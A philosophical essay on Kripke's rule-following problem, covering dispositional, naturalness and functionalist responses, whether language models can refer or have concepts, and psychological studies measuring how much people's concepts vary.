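Paul Horwich's theory suggests a reason for ignoring slips. He holds that a word's meaning depends on the basic facts about how people use it, which are the facts that explain the rest of its use. If the best explanation of Ruth's answers is that she follows one regular pattern and is sometimes tired, the answers she gives because she is tired don't affect what she means.

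Smith is a harder case, because forgetting to carry may be part of the best explanation of his answers. Explanation may not settle the question about enormous numbers either. We can explain everything Ruth will ever write by describing how she works through columns, without deciding whether she is using addition or a function that differs from it only for numbers she never reaches. Horwich denies that we should expect to be able to read off what a word applies to from the basic fact about its use. That weakens the objection, but a critic can still ask what connects the two.

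Hannah Ginsborg adds an attitude to the disposition instead of selecting among dispositions. On her account, Ruth is disposed both to say 125 and to take that answer to be correct in light of how she has used "+" before. This attitude is primitive, meaning that Ruth can have it without first grasping a rule. It is supposed to distinguish people, who use words with understanding, from automata that merely produce the same responses.

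The responses still have to determine which rule Ruth is following, so Ginsborg faces the same difficulties about finitude and error. Smith presumably takes 28 to fit his earlier answers too. A sceptic can also ask whether Ruth takes her answer to be correct or "quorrect", where being quorrect involves being correct until some time t and not correct afterwards. Ginsborg replies that the concept of correctness is a special case that cannot be reinterpreted in this way. Reiland thinks she needs to say more to make this plausible.

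Reiland adds a difficulty that applies to ordinary words. Suppose Ruth sees an artwork that looks like a table and calls it a table. She may have been fooled, or she may have decided to use the word for such artworks from now on. In either case, she could be exercising her old disposition to say "table" and to take the word to fit. Reiland therefore doubts that Ginsborg's account can distinguish a mistaken belief from a new meaning. A tester faces the same problem, because Ruth would give the same answer in both cases.

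### Are some meanings more natural than others?

David Lewis accepts that a speaker's use of a word fits more than one meaning, and he looks outside the speaker for a way to choose between them. In his view, some properties and relations are more natural than others, meaning that they match the structure of the world better, and the right interpretation assigns the most natural meaning that fits the use. All sums have something in common as cases of adding, whereas quus joins two different operations at an arbitrary point. Lewis says that quadding is "worse by a disjunction", and so less eligible to be what anyone intends. Green is more eligible than grue for the same reason.

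Lewis makes naturalness part of what determines meaning, so it helps to create the fact that Kripke's sceptic says is missing. This differs from saying that simple hypotheses are more likely to be true. Burgess (2016), in *Kripke on Functionalism*, compares the idea to splitting a crystal. A jeweller taps a small part of the surface, the crystal splits along one of its existing planes, and that plane then determines where further taps should fall. Burgess himself responds to the idea with "the incredulous stare", Lewis's phrase for a common reaction to his metaphysics.

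A more specific worry is that naturalness was introduced to explain resemblance and laws of nature, and Boghossian sees no obvious notion that covers both natural properties and natural functions. Mathematicians may be able to supply one for limited purposes. *Filter Equivariant Functions* (2025) starts from the quus problem and looks for symmetries that characterise consistent ways of extending functions on lists to longer lists. Even if such a symmetry picks out a single continuation, Lewis would still need an argument that it determines what Ruth means.

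Naturalness also helps more with the problem of finitude than with the problem of error. Smith's answers exactly fit the rule of adding each column separately and dropping the carry, which is a simple function with no arbitrary break in it. A principle that selects the most natural meaning consistent with his use would therefore assign him that rule rather than addition.

### Kripke on machines

Kripke denied that we can avoid these difficulties by starting with a machine, whose program seems to determine what it is doing. He argued this in a long footnote to his book and in lectures in 1984. According to Burgess, Kripke was speaking for himself in the lectures, not for Wittgenstein. His target was functionalism, the theory that mental states, like the steps of a program, are defined by what they do and not by what they are made of. Buechner's *Not Even Computing Machines Can Follow Rules*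 (2011) treats the argument as a corollary of Kripke's case against dispositions.

Burgess uses multiplication as an example. A machine with a fixed amount of memory can add numbers of any length, one digit at a time, but it cannot multiply every pair of them. So no real machine multiplies, if multiplying means giving the product for every pair of numbers.

A defender of the dispositional view who appeals to a Turing machine, Alan Turing's model of a computer with unlimited memory, is appealing to an abstract program. Any physical device that runs the program will sometimes malfunction and eventually break down. The device's outputs will also fit what Burgess calls "nultiplication", which gives the product for numbers smaller than N and zero otherwise, where N can be greater than the number of elementary particles in the visible universe.

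The defender may then say that the device multiplies because it would give the product if nothing went wrong. Kripke answers that whether something has gone wrong depends on which program the device is supposed to be running, and Burgess regards this as the crucial step. A machine that prints 5 for 68 + 57 has malfunctioned if it is an adder, but is working properly if it is a quadder. A physicist who traced every current could explain why it printed 5 without discovering which description was right.

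Tanswell and Berg (2025), in *The Philosophical Prospects of Large Language Models in the Future of Mathematics*, give two real examples of computers making arithmetic errors. Early Pentium processors had a bug that caused errors when they divided certain numbers. When Tanswell and Berg wrote, Google's calculator gave 0 for 999,999,999,999,999 minus 999,999,999,999,998 because of the way it stored large numbers. They describe the calculator as a computer that makes errors even when it functions as intended. Its program was supposed to output 0 in this case, even though the correct difference is 1.

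In practice, we decide such cases by asking what the engineers meant to build. Kripke accepts this method for ordinary machines, but not for a device that fell from the sky. The method also moves the problem to the engineer, because the sceptic can ask what made it true that she meant subtraction. We can't use it for brains at all, since no human engineer designed them. Buechner (2018), in *Does Kripke's Argument Against Functionalism Undermine the Standard View*, extends the argument to ordinary computers and considers letting users stipulate what a machine computes. He leaves open which users would have the right to do so.

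In *Kripke on functionalism and automata*, Stabler (1987) defends the standard account of what it is for a physical system to compute a function, arguing that the account can avoid Kripke's criticisms without becoming circular. *A new problem for naturalizing logico-mathematical knowledge?* (2026) concludes instead that physical properties alone cannot make anything objectively follow a mathematical rule.

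An engineer could try to define a fault without mentioning anyone's intentions. If one component in a machine behaves differently from a thousand similar ones, it is probably faulty. This test can identify a broken wire, but it would not have found the Pentium bug, because the affected chips all shared it and comparing them would have shown nothing unusual.

### What a network's weights leave open

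A trained network looks like a better case for dispositionalism than a person does. Its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and the method of running it fix an output, or a probability for each possible output, for every input up to some maximum length. A tester with a copy can run it on any of these inputs, and it doesn't get tired. Engineers can also judge the hardware against the weights, counting any output that differs from what the weights imply as a hardware error.

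Nothing in a network's weights marks any of its outputs as a mistake in addition. If the network answers 28 to 19 + 19, the weights explain that answer as completely as they explain its correct ones. We could describe the network as adding badly, or as perfectly computing a different function that gives 28 for 19 and 19. The problem of finitude also returns, because the network can only process text up to a maximum length and has no disposition to answer questions that exceed it.

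The question of whether a system is adding badly or doing something else arises in experiments. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, report that models trained on addition were almost perfect on numbers of the lengths seen in training, but their accuracy collapsed on longer ones. Many of the six remedies they examined extended the range of lengths the models could handle, but none removed the collapse. They argue that a model that had acquired the rule should get worse only gradually, through limits of memory or precision, and that the plus/quus problem predicts the sharp failure.

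The collapse in accuracy is good evidence that these models' dispositions depart from addition, but I don't think it settles which rule they follow. A sharp failure can also come from a limit on the size of the numbers a system can handle. An eight-digit pocket calculator, for example, fails abruptly on longer sums, and we still say that it adds. Kripke's argument would also apply just as well to a network that made no errors within its maximum length.

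Barman and colleagues also gave models an explicit procedure for adding column by column and asked them to write out every step. Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 90% with five-digit numbers to 39% with thirty-five-digit numbers. If it made slips at a constant rate per digit, its accuracy would fall to about 48% (0.9^7, since the numbers are seven times as long), so accumulated slips could explain much of the fall. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct fell from 82% to 0%, whereas the same calculation gives about 25%. Qwen's smaller decline does not show that it was following the procedure, because only 24 of its 90 correct answers to the five-digit sums came with a correct record of the steps.

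The researchers needed a standard to call any of these answers wrong, and they used addition. This is a legitimate way to measure how far the model agrees with addition, but it doesn't show whether the model is using a different rule or applying addition badly.

Suppose that a typing error put "19 + 19 = 28" into the examples used to train a network. Training would push the network towards 28, but its makers would call the example a mistake because they intended the network to learn addition. The standard would therefore come from the makers rather than from the desired outputs used in training.

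*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* appeals to design intention in this way to explain how a language model's outputs can have meaning. Kripke's question applies to the designer too. A more ordinary difficulty is that the makers of a network may have no view about some cases. If they trained a classifier on visits to the restaurant with the "No Dogs Permitted" notice, for example, they might never have thought about monkeys. Their intentions would then not settle whether its verdict on Bill's monkey was a mistake.

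Others appeal to the practice of correcting one another. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) holds that a machine can match the regularities of arithmetic without following the rule of addition, because following a rule requires a place in a practice where others can evaluate, correct and justify what one does. Barman and colleagues similarly contrast speakers, who are held to a rule by an ongoing practice, with models that are tested on a fixed set of questions. The contrast is less clear for a model whose developers collect complaints about wrong sums and retrain it. People correct that model repeatedly, much as a teacher corrects a pupil, although the model may have no part in deciding what counts as a correction.

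## What does it take to have a concept?

Smith, who adds without carrying, may have the concept of addition and apply it badly, or he may have a different concept. The same question arises about everyday words. Suppose Dana and Eli both accept the definition "A vehicle is a machine for carrying people or goods", but Dana counts an escalator as a vehicle and Eli does not. They agree about how escalators work, and each repeats their own answer a month later, so their criteria for calling something a vehicle probably differ. Whether their concepts differ too depends on what having a concept involves.

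Philosophers disagree about what kind of thing a concept is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) describes three main views: concepts are mental representations (items in the mind that combine into thoughts, roughly as words combine into sentences), abilities, or abstract objects like the meanings of words. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, the first view is now standard in that field. Whichever view is right, we can still ask what a person must be able to do, or how she must be related to the world and to other people, to have a particular concept.

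### The ability to sort instances

On the simplest account, a person has the concept of a cat if they can tell cats from other things. Philosophers who treat concepts as abilities, such as Michael Dummett and Anthony Kenny, usually require that the person can also make some inferences, for example from "it's a cat" to "it's an animal".

The best argument for explaining concepts through the use of words resembles Wittgenstein's point about mental images. If an image or an inner word comes to Dana's mind when she thinks of cats, we still have to explain what makes it stand for cats. Dummett therefore thinks we should directly explain what she can do with the public word "cat".

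The main objection to equating having a concept with being able to sort things is that it's possible to have either one without the other. A vending machine sorts coins by weight and size, but nobody thinks it has the concept of money. Most people can think about quarks without being able to identify one. Sorting also fails to distinguish concepts that apply to exactly the same things, such as the concepts of a triangle with equal sides and a triangle with equal angles. Adding inferences to the account helps distinguish the two triangle concepts, but then the account must specify which inferences matter.

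Bulov, in *Metaphysics of concepts*, defends a more complex version, on which a concept consists of one managing ability and the other abilities it coordinates. He argues that this explains how someone can partly have a concept. On this view, Dana and Eli might share most of the abilities but differ in a few, so asking whether they have the same concept would be too crude.

### Peacocke's possession conditions

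Christopher Peacocke says more exactly which inferences matter. In *A Study of Concepts* (1992), he proposes that the nature of a concept is determined by a correct account of what it takes to possess it. Jerry Fodor quotes this principle in his review of the book, *Unpacking a dog*, in the London Review of Books, along with Peacocke's example, the concept that we express by "and". Conjunction, in this account, is the concept C that a thinker can possess only if she finds steps of these forms primitively compelling, and finds them so because they have these forms:

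- from the separate premises p and q, to the conclusion p C q
- from p C q, to p
- from p C q, to q

A step is primitively compelling for Eli if he finds it compelling without deriving it from anything else or treating its correctness as depending on anything further. For example, when he hears that it is cold and wet, he concludes that it is wet without needing a reason for that step. If he used "and" to mean "or", he would not find the second and third steps compelling.

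These three forms settle what "and" contributes to the truth of a sentence. If the first never leads from truth to falsehood, p C q must be true whenever p and q are both true. If the other two never do, p C q must be false whenever either part is false. Only conjunction meets both conditions. This is the best argument for Peacocke's approach, since it shows how a fact about someone's reasoning could determine what her concept is about. Kripke's objection about finitude also applies, since Eli has no reaction to sentences too long for him to read. Peacocke's requirement that he respond to the form is supposed to cover those sentences, but the sceptic can ask what makes that form the form of "and".

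The approach is harder to extend to words like "cat". *Posséder un concept selon Peacocke* (2001) objects that it relies on a dubious distinction between inferences that are part of having a concept and inferences that depend on factual beliefs. Nearly everyone infers "it's an animal" from "it's a cat". But Hilary Putnam imagined discovering that all cats had always been robots controlled from Mars. We would probably conclude that cats were not animals, rather than that there had never been any cats. If so, the inference depended on a belief we could give up while keeping the concept. The paper also argues that Peacocke's account is circular, and that his conditions conflict with the requirement that different people can share a concept.

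Peacocke's later book, *Truly Understood*, gives truth and reference a larger role in explaining what it is to grasp a concept than his earlier theory did, according to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews.

### Evans's Generality Constraint

In *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), Gareth Evans proposed a condition on all conceptual thought, called the Generality Constraint. Under this constraint, if Eli can think that the dog is asleep and that the cat is hungry, he must also be able to think that the dog is hungry and that the cat is asleep. Many philosophers restrict the constraint to combinations that make sense, so Eli need not be able to think that the number seven is asleep.

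The constraint explains why responding reliably to something is not enough for having a concept of it. A frog that snaps at passing flies may have an inner state that responds to them, but nothing in this behaviour suggests that the frog could think of a fly as dead or of a stone as moving. Elisabeth Camp distinguishes a weaker and a stronger way of meeting the constraint. An animal might meet it in the weaker way if it can represent a blue fruit only while looking at one. A person meets it in the stronger way because she can combine the same elements when no blue fruit is present, and can reason about what she would do if she found one.

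However, the constraint is of little use as a test of which concept somebody has. Dana and Eli can both entertain the thoughts that an escalator is broken, that a vehicle is broken and that an escalator is a vehicle, though Eli considers the last one false. Someone who meant quus by "+" could combine that concept with others as freely as Ruth combines the concept of addition. Evans's constraint may therefore help to show that a thinker has concepts, but not which ones.

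### Fodor and the problem of misclassification

Fodor wanted to separate having a concept from any particular skill or belief, so on his view Eli can have the concept of a dog without accepting any definition of "dog". Eli's concept is a mental symbol, and it is about dogs because something's being a dog is lawfully connected to that symbol's occurring in Eli's mind. *The Content and Acquisition of Lexical Concepts* (Horsey, 2006) summarises the underlying thesis as the claim that a concept's content consists entirely in lawful relations between mind and world.

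Fodor described most rival theories as forms of "pragmatism" because they treat having a concept as mainly knowing how to do something. His own view was that to have the concept of a prime number is to be able to think about prime numbers as such. McGinn quotes this formula in *Fodor on Concept Possession* and objects that being able to think about something is also an ability, and that Fodor's view is therefore another form of the pragmatism he opposed.

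The best argument for Fodor's theory is that people with very different beliefs seem to share concepts. A vet and a three-year-old share few general beliefs about dogs, but if the child says "My dog is ill", the vet will understand. If each has a symbol that carries information about dogs, they can share the concept without agreeing about what dogs are like.

The theory has difficulty explaining mistakes. Suppose Eli regularly mistakes foxes for dogs at dusk. Foxes at dusk also cause his symbol in a lawful way, so it seems to carry the information that something is either a dog or a fox at dusk. If the symbol means that, Eli was right about the foxes. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, give the example of a frog whose neural state responds to flies and occasionally to bees. If the state means "fly or bee", the frog never misclassifies anything. Kripke raised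 the same problem of error for dispositions, but about answers to sums instead of the causes of a thought.

Fodor replied that the connection between foxes and Eli's symbol depends on the connection between dogs and the symbol, but not the reverse. Foxes cause the symbol only because dogs do and Eli confuses the two. If dogs stopped causing it, foxes would stop as well, but if he learned to recognise foxes, dogs would still cause it. The symbol therefore means "dog", and using it for a fox is a mistake. Critics ask what makes these claims about dependence true, and suspect that we accept them only because we already know what Eli means.

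Other philosophers, including Fred Dretske and Ruth Millikan, appeal to function. If evolution or learning selected an inner state in a frog for responding to flies, then a response to a bee is a malfunction. This gives a standard of correctness that doesn't depend on what the frog usually does. It may still leave more than one candidate for what the state represents, because a state that helped the frog's ancestors catch flies also helped them catch small dark moving things.

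### Arthritis, elms and vixens

None of these accounts gives other speakers much of a role. In *Individualism and the Mental* (1979), Tyler Burge argued that other people help to determine which concepts we have. He describes a man who has had arthritis for years and has many true beliefs about it. The man comes to believe that it has spread to his thigh, and tells his doctor. The doctor explains that arthritis is an inflammation of the joints, so he can't have it in his thigh. The man accepts this and asks what else might be wrong.

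We naturally say that the patient had a false belief about arthritis. He could not have had that belief without the concept of arthritis, even though he applied it to a case outside the dictionary definition. Burge then imagines the same man, with the same body, experiences and habits of speech, in a community where doctors use "arthritis" for a wider range of ailments, including some in the thigh. There the word does not mean arthritis, and the man's belief may be true. If Burge is right, the two men have different concepts despite these similarities, and no test of the patient alone could reveal which one he has.

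Burge's best evidence that the patient shares the doctor's concept is how the patient reacts to being corrected. He accepts that he was wrong about his illness, and doesn't answer that he was right by his own definition. This is evidence against the objection that he had his own concept all along, covering certain pains in joints and thighs, and was mistaken only about which word doctors use for it. Burge also accepts that some misunderstandings are too great for us to use the misunderstood word in reporting a person's beliefs. If someone thinks that "orangutan" is the name of a fruit drink, we shouldn't report him as believing that he drank an orangutan at breakfast.

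Putnam had already reached a similar conclusion about the reference of words. In *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975), he says that he cannot tell an elm from a beech and thinks of each simply as a deciduous tree. His word "elm" still refers to elms and his word "beech" to beeches, because he belongs to a community in which some people can tell them apart. He calls this the division of linguistic labour. He would give the same description for both words, so the description cannot settle which trees each word applies to.

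A critic might allow ignorance about trees and diseases but insist that some sentences are too basic for anyone who understands them to reject. Timothy Williamson challenges this in *The Philosophy of Philosophy* (2007) with the sentence "Every vixen is a vixen". He imagines two speakers who don't accept it:

- Peter thinks that "Every F is a G" is true only if there is at least one F, as many logicians once held. He also believes a conspiracy theory according to which foxes do not exist.
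- Stephen thinks that a sentence about a borderline case is neither true nor false. He regards some evolutionary ancestors of foxes as borderline vixens. For such an animal, he holds that even "if it is a vixen, it is a vixen" fails to be true, so the generalisation is not true either.

Both learned English in the usual way and can discuss foxes with anyone. Williamson argues that they understand "every" and "vixen" but have mistaken theories of logic, as a trained logician might. He concludes that understanding a sentence never requires accepting it. Defenders of possession conditions can answer that Peter still feels inclined to accept the sentence, but his theory overrides the inclination. Williamson replies that someone who has held such a theory for long enough could lose the inclination and still speak competently.

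Williamson's examples make it hard to test whether a speaker has a concept. If no single answer is necessary for having it, testers have to look for competence across a wide range of uses. Williamson does not say how many errors a speaker can make before they no longer understand, and there is probably no such number.

### Concept and conception

Many philosophers describe these cases by distinguishing a concept from a conception. A conception is one thinker's beliefs about what falls under a concept. Burge's patient and his doctor have the same concept of arthritis but different conceptions of it, because only the patient believes that it can affect the thigh. When the doctor corrects him, the patient revises his conception but keeps the same concept.

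The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin used the distinction between concepts and conceptions to explain rules. A father tells his children not to treat other people unfairly. He has certain examples in mind, but he may later accept that his instruction also covered something he had not thought of or had once thought fair. Dworkin says the father was appealing to the concept of fairness, not laying down his own conception of it. The children can therefore disagree with him about a case while still trying to follow his instruction.

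A difference in verdicts can show that two people use different criteria, and so probably have different conceptions, but showing that they have different concepts takes a further argument. The danger in distinguishing concepts from conceptions is that an observer could attribute any disagreement to conceptions. Anyone who says that Dana and Eli share a concept therefore needs to explain what makes it the same one, and the accounts give different answers.

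| Account | Do Dana and Eli have one concept of a vehicle or two? | Behaviour that would be evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Ability to sort | Two, if the difference is stable; on Bulov's version, perhaps the same one in part | Verdicts on many cases, repeated to exclude slips |
| Peacocke | One, unless they differ over a step that possessing the concept requires | Which inferences each makes without needing a reason |
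| Evans | The constraint doesn't settle it | New combinations, which show whether each has a concept at all |
| Fodor | One, if their symbols carry information about the same things | What prompts each to think "vehicle", and which errors disappear when they can see better |
| Burge and Putnam | Usually one, if they rely on the same community | Whether they accept correction and treat the disagreement as being about vehicles |
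| Williamson | One, if both are generally competent with the word | Ordinary conversation on many subjects; no single answer decides |

On most of these accounts, Ana and Ben, the customers who disagree about the guide dog, have the same concept of a dog, but the accounts differ again on whether the two share a concept of breaking the rule. Experiments have measured how much people vary in applying everyday words, but the table suggests that variation in people's judgments alone can't show how many concepts they have.

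### Whether language models can refer

A language model learns mainly from text, so several of these accounts seem to count against its having concepts. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller compare it to a clever octopus that eavesdrops on messages between two people on land. The octopus might learn to imitate everything they write about coconuts, but it has never been on land and can't connect the word to a coconut. Bender and Koller conclude that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn its meaning.

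Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, replies that this demands more of models than we demand of people. Suppose Martha has never heard of Barack Obama until a conspiracy theorist tells her that he was not born in the United States. Her only belief about him is false, and she couldn't pick him out. But when she asks who Obama is, she is asking about Obama. Kripke explained such cases by a chain of communication, in which someone gives a person a name and each speaker passes on its reference to the next.

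The difficulty for models is that Kripke also required a speaker who picks up a name to intend to use it as others did. If someone hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark, she starts a new chain. Koch assumes that models have no mental states and so no intentions. He argues that the requirement is meant to keep later uses continuous with earlier ones, and that a model's design does this without intentions, because training makes the model use words as the training texts do. He extends the argument to terms such as "water", "gold" and "tiger", whose reference people can fix by pointing to samples and pass on in the same way.

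If Koch is right, a model that outputs "He has arthritis in his thigh" has produced a false statement about arthritis. The mistake would not show that the model's word has a private meaning. But Koch's argument is about what words refer to, and in it he assumes that models have no beliefs or other thoughts. A model's word "arthritis" could therefore refer to arthritis even if the model lacks the concept.

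According to Millière and Buckner, other philosophers reach similar conclusions with fewer requirements. Jessica Pepp thinks mechanical repetition can be enough to pass on a word's reference. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald treat models as a cultural technology whose outputs get their meaning from human writing. They also identify a problem for any such view. A model can apparently introduce a new name, for instance for part of a picture it has just made out of typed characters, and it could not have inherited that name's reference from its training texts. They suggest that we may attribute an intention to the model if doing so best explains its behaviour.

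### Whether language models can have concepts

The philosopher Patrick Butlin argues that whether a system has a concept depends on what the system is for. He compared GPT-3, a model released in 2020 that predicted the next word of a text, with an imagined medical chatbot. The chatbot's function is to diagnose patients and recommend treatment. To do this, it needs internal states that keep track of rashes and headaches. GPT-3's function was to continue texts, so it needed to keep track only of words. People could use it to answer medical questions, but Butlin argues that a use cannot determine what a system's internal states represent unless it shaped how the system was made.

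Butlin then combines this argument with the ideas of Burge and Putnam. If the chatbot calls a felt-tip pen mark a tattoo, and changes how it uses the word when the user corrects it, it defers to human speakers as Burge's patient defers to his doctor. It can then share their concept even though it has never seen skin. Its conception will be peculiar, with a great deal of textbook knowledge but no experience of pain or colour. Butlin points out that Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind from infancy, clearly understood English.

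The contrast between the two systems is less sharp now that developers build chatbots by giving a next-word predictor further training. Millière and Buckner report that Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Millière reply along similar lines, arguing that training a model on human preferences selects internal states partly because they contribute to factually accurate answers, which could give those states the function of representing the world. Whether it does presumably depends on how far raters reward accuracy. If they cannot tell an accurate diagnosis from a plausible one, training selects for plausibility.

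Deference is also harder to establish for a model than for Burge's patient. The patient keeps the doctor's correction and would use it in his next conversation. Koch notes that most models do not learn permanently from what users type, so a correction affects only the chat in which it is made. A chatbot that accepted every correction, including wrong ones, would not be following expert usage. A tester could check this by offering true and false corrections and seeing which the model adopts.

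The Generality Constraint calls for different evidence. Millière and Buckner describe experiments in which researchers train a network on a restricted set of examples and then test it on new combinations. Standard transformers, the type of network behind most language models, were almost perfect at putting familiar words into familiar structures but failed almost completely on new structures, such as phrases nested more deeply than in training. Later researchers traced some of these failures to artefacts in the test material, and removing the artefacts improved results significantly. The experiments used artificial data, so they show what such networks can learn under controlled conditions and are only indirect evidence about commercial chatbots.

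Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill rely on a broader version of the idea behind Peacocke's conditions, that a concept's meaning comes from its role among other concepts. "Perpetual motion machine" is meaningful although no such machine exists, and texts contain abundant evidence of how people connect the phrase with others. A model might therefore learn a concept's role from text alone. One difficulty Millière and Buckner raise is that if every connection matters, any change of belief alters every concept. Another is that it is unclear whether the statistical connections a model learns are inferences or only resemble them.

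*How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?* (2026), a talk abstract that has not been peer-reviewed, suggests borrowing tests devised for infants, animals and patients with brain injuries. Its main claim is that current models succeed and fail in patterns unlike those of any natural system. That makes it risky to treat a model's success on a few tasks as a sign of the other abilities that usually accompany such success in people.

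### The objection from practice

Some critics think all this evidence is of the wrong kind. They extend the earlier argument about addition to words in general, claiming that following a rule requires taking part in a practice of mutual correction. The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars gave an influential account of how people come to do so. *Use Theory of Meaning and Generative AI* (Janović and Babič, 2026) explains that he distinguished obeying a rule from merely conforming to it, and put a third kind of behaviour between them. For example, experienced speakers train a child to move from "it has been raining" to "the streets are wet". Because of this training, the child follows the pattern before she can state any rule. The adults can state the rule and use it to criticise her.

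A model's training resembles the first stage of this process, since people reward some of its responses and not others. The critics' point concerns the later stage, when the learner joins in criticising others. *Asymmetric Communication* argues that in conversations with language models, only people enforce correctness and are accountable for what follows. A model may produce a sentence such as "I was wrong", but this does not commit it to anything for which others can hold it responsible. The paper draws on Robert Brandom's view that to mean something is to take part in giving and asking for reasons.

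A defender of models can answer that this confuses having a concept with being responsible. A person with severe amnesia may be unable to stand by what she said an hour ago, but we don't conclude that she has no concept of rain. The critic can reply that she still belongs to a community whose members corrected her and were once corrected by her. So the two sides disagree about whether a model can share a community's concepts by inheriting its words and adjusting to its corrections, or must also be able to hold others to the same standards.

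Further test cases are unlikely to settle that disagreement. *Asymmetric Communication* says that its criterion is about a system's position in a practice, and that no behavioural evidence could show that a system meets it. A model could give the same diagnosis as a good doctor for every patient and still not meet the criterion. The paper leaves open whether future institutions could give an artificial system the required position.

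## When people disagree about cases, do they have different concepts?

Dana and Eli's disagreement about escalators is ordinary, since people usually agree about the clear members of a category and disagree about things near its edge. In a study by the psychologist James Hampton, described in the textbook chapter *Nature of Categories*, people narrowly accepted sinks as kitchen utensils and seaweed as a vegetable, and narrowly rejected sponges and tomatoes. A result this close could mean that people have different concepts of a vegetable, or that hardly anyone has a settled view about tomatoes.

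### Stable differences and wavering

In *Natural categories*, McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978) asked 30 Princeton students to decide twice, in separate sessions, whether each of 540 items belonged to a named category, for example whether an apple is a fruit. Another 24 students rated how typical each item was of its category.

In McCloskey and Glucksberg's study, students agreed with one another, and with their own earlier answers, that chairs are furniture and cucumbers are not. For items of intermediate typicality, such as bookends, they disagreed with one another and often changed their own answers. One item had an average typicality rating of 8.04 out of 10, yet students said it was outside the category 53% of the time. McCloskey and Glucksberg concluded that natural categories are fuzzy sets, with no clear boundary between members and non-members.

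A single session could not have shown whether the students firmly disagreed or were unsure. Suppose that 20 of the 30 students say bookends are furniture. Those 20 might always say so and the other 10 never, or all 30 might be unsure, each with a two-in-three chance of saying yes each time they are asked. If their views are firm, nobody will change their answer in the second session, but if they are all unsure, each student has a 4/9 chance of changing (2 × 2/3 × 1/3), so about 13 will.

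Real groups probably fall between these extremes. A tester can compare how often people disagree with themselves with how often they disagree with one another. If the two rates are equal, wavering could explain all the disagreement. If people disagree with one another much more often than with themselves, some of the difference between them is stable.

The interval between sessions affects this comparison. After a few minutes, people may remember their first answer and repeat it. After a month, as in the study by Verheyen and colleagues, some may have changed their criterion. Retesting also doesn't rule out a stable difference in beliefs about the facts. If Eli wrongly believes that bookends are always fixed to the wall, he may give the same answer every time.

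Murthy, Griffiths and Hawkins (2022), in *Shades of confusion*, compared variation between people with variation within each person in the colours they associate with words. They analysed the answers of 485 people, each of whom chose one of 88 colours for each of 40 words and then went through all the words again. The more people differed from one another about a word, the further apart a person's own two choices tended to be (the correlation was 0.81). Yet a person's own choices were closer together, on average, than the choices of different people. Much of the disagreement therefore reflected uncertainty within each person, and some of it probably reflected lasting differences between people. These proportions may not carry over to categories, because associating a colour with fairness is different from judging what is fair.

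Even stable disagreement about an item like bookends might come from different thresholds rather than different criteria. In *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories* (1998), Hampton reanalysed McCloskey and Glucksberg's data and found that the chance of a "yes" depended strongly on how typical the item was. This is roughly what we would expect if everyone compared items with the same typical examples but differed in how close a match they required. Hampton traced some of the systematic exceptions to the effect of unfamiliarity on the typicality ratings. However, a curve for the whole group can hide smaller groups who rank the items differently, as Verheyen and Storms looked for with hiking and darts.

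### Counting the variants of a concept

Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, tried to count how many versions of a concept exist in a population. They recruited 1,799 people in the United States for their first experiment. Half answered questions about ten animals and half about ten American politicians. Each participant had a single target, such as "finch", and saw all 36 pairs of the other nine animals or politicians. For each pair, they chose the one more similar to the target, for example whether a whale or a penguin is more similar to a finch. Participants answered every question twice and gave the same answer both times in 88% of cases.

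The researchers then used a statistical model called a Chinese restaurant process to group people with similar patterns of answers. The model balances having few groups, which is simpler, against having more, which fits the answers better. It is named after an imagined restaurant where each table stands for a group. Each new customer is more likely to join a table the more people are sitting there, but always has some chance of starting a new one. The model combines this seating rule with how well each grouping explains the answers, allowing for about as much inconsistency as participants showed when they answered twice.

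The seating rule favours small numbers of groups only mildly. With the setting Marti and colleagues chose, the rule gives an average of about five groups for 100 people before any answers are considered, and only a one-in-a-hundred chance that everyone belongs to one group. They found similar numbers of groups when they treated every possible grouping as equally likely, but that assumption makes a single group even less likely at the outset. With 36 answers from each person, the data probably outweighed either starting assumption.

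Any sample may miss rare variants. Ecologists face the same problem when they estimate the number of species in a forest from the animals they have caught. If they caught many species only once, there are probably others they did not catch at all. Marti and colleagues borrowed an estimator based on this idea. Its basic form adds about f₁²/(2f₂) to the number of groups observed, where f₁ is the number of groups with one member and f₂ is the number with two. Suppose 100 people fall into 12 groups, four with one member and two with two. The estimator adds 4²/(2 × 2) = 4, for an estimated total of 16. The researchers used a refined version that also uses the numbers of groups with three and four members.

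Their second experiment used features instead of similarity. Sixteen people listed adjectives for the animals or the politicians. Then 1,000 others answered yes-or-no questions, such as "Is a finch smart?", about 105 adjectives for each of two animals or two politicians. Each question again came up twice, and 86% of the repeated answers matched.

| | Animals | Politicians |
|---|---|---|
| Variants per word in the sample, from similarity judgements | 5 to 13 | 9 to 19 |
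| Variants per word in the sample, from feature judgements | 6 to 11 | 6 to 16 |
| Chance that two people share a variant, from similarity judgements | 14% to 70% | 13% to 33% |

The chance that two people share a variant depends mostly on the largest groups. If three groups contained 50%, 30% and 20% of the population, two people chosen at random would belong to the same group 38% of the time (0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2²). So a word can have many variants even if most people share one of them. For at least one animal, two people had about a 70% chance of sharing a variant, but for every politician they were more likely to differ.

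For the wider population, the ecological estimator gave roughly 5 to 50 variants per word in the first experiment and 6 to 66 in the second. The figure in the paper's abstract is at least ten to thirty variants even for common nouns, which is higher than the lowest of these estimates.

Marti and colleagues consider the agreement between the two experiments strong support for their conclusion. They report a cosine similarity of 0.92 between the numbers of groups found for each word, where 1 would mean the two sets were exactly proportional. But two unrelated lists of positive numbers in these ranges could easily have a similarity of about 0.9. The better evidence is that both experiments found several groups for every word, using different questions and participants.

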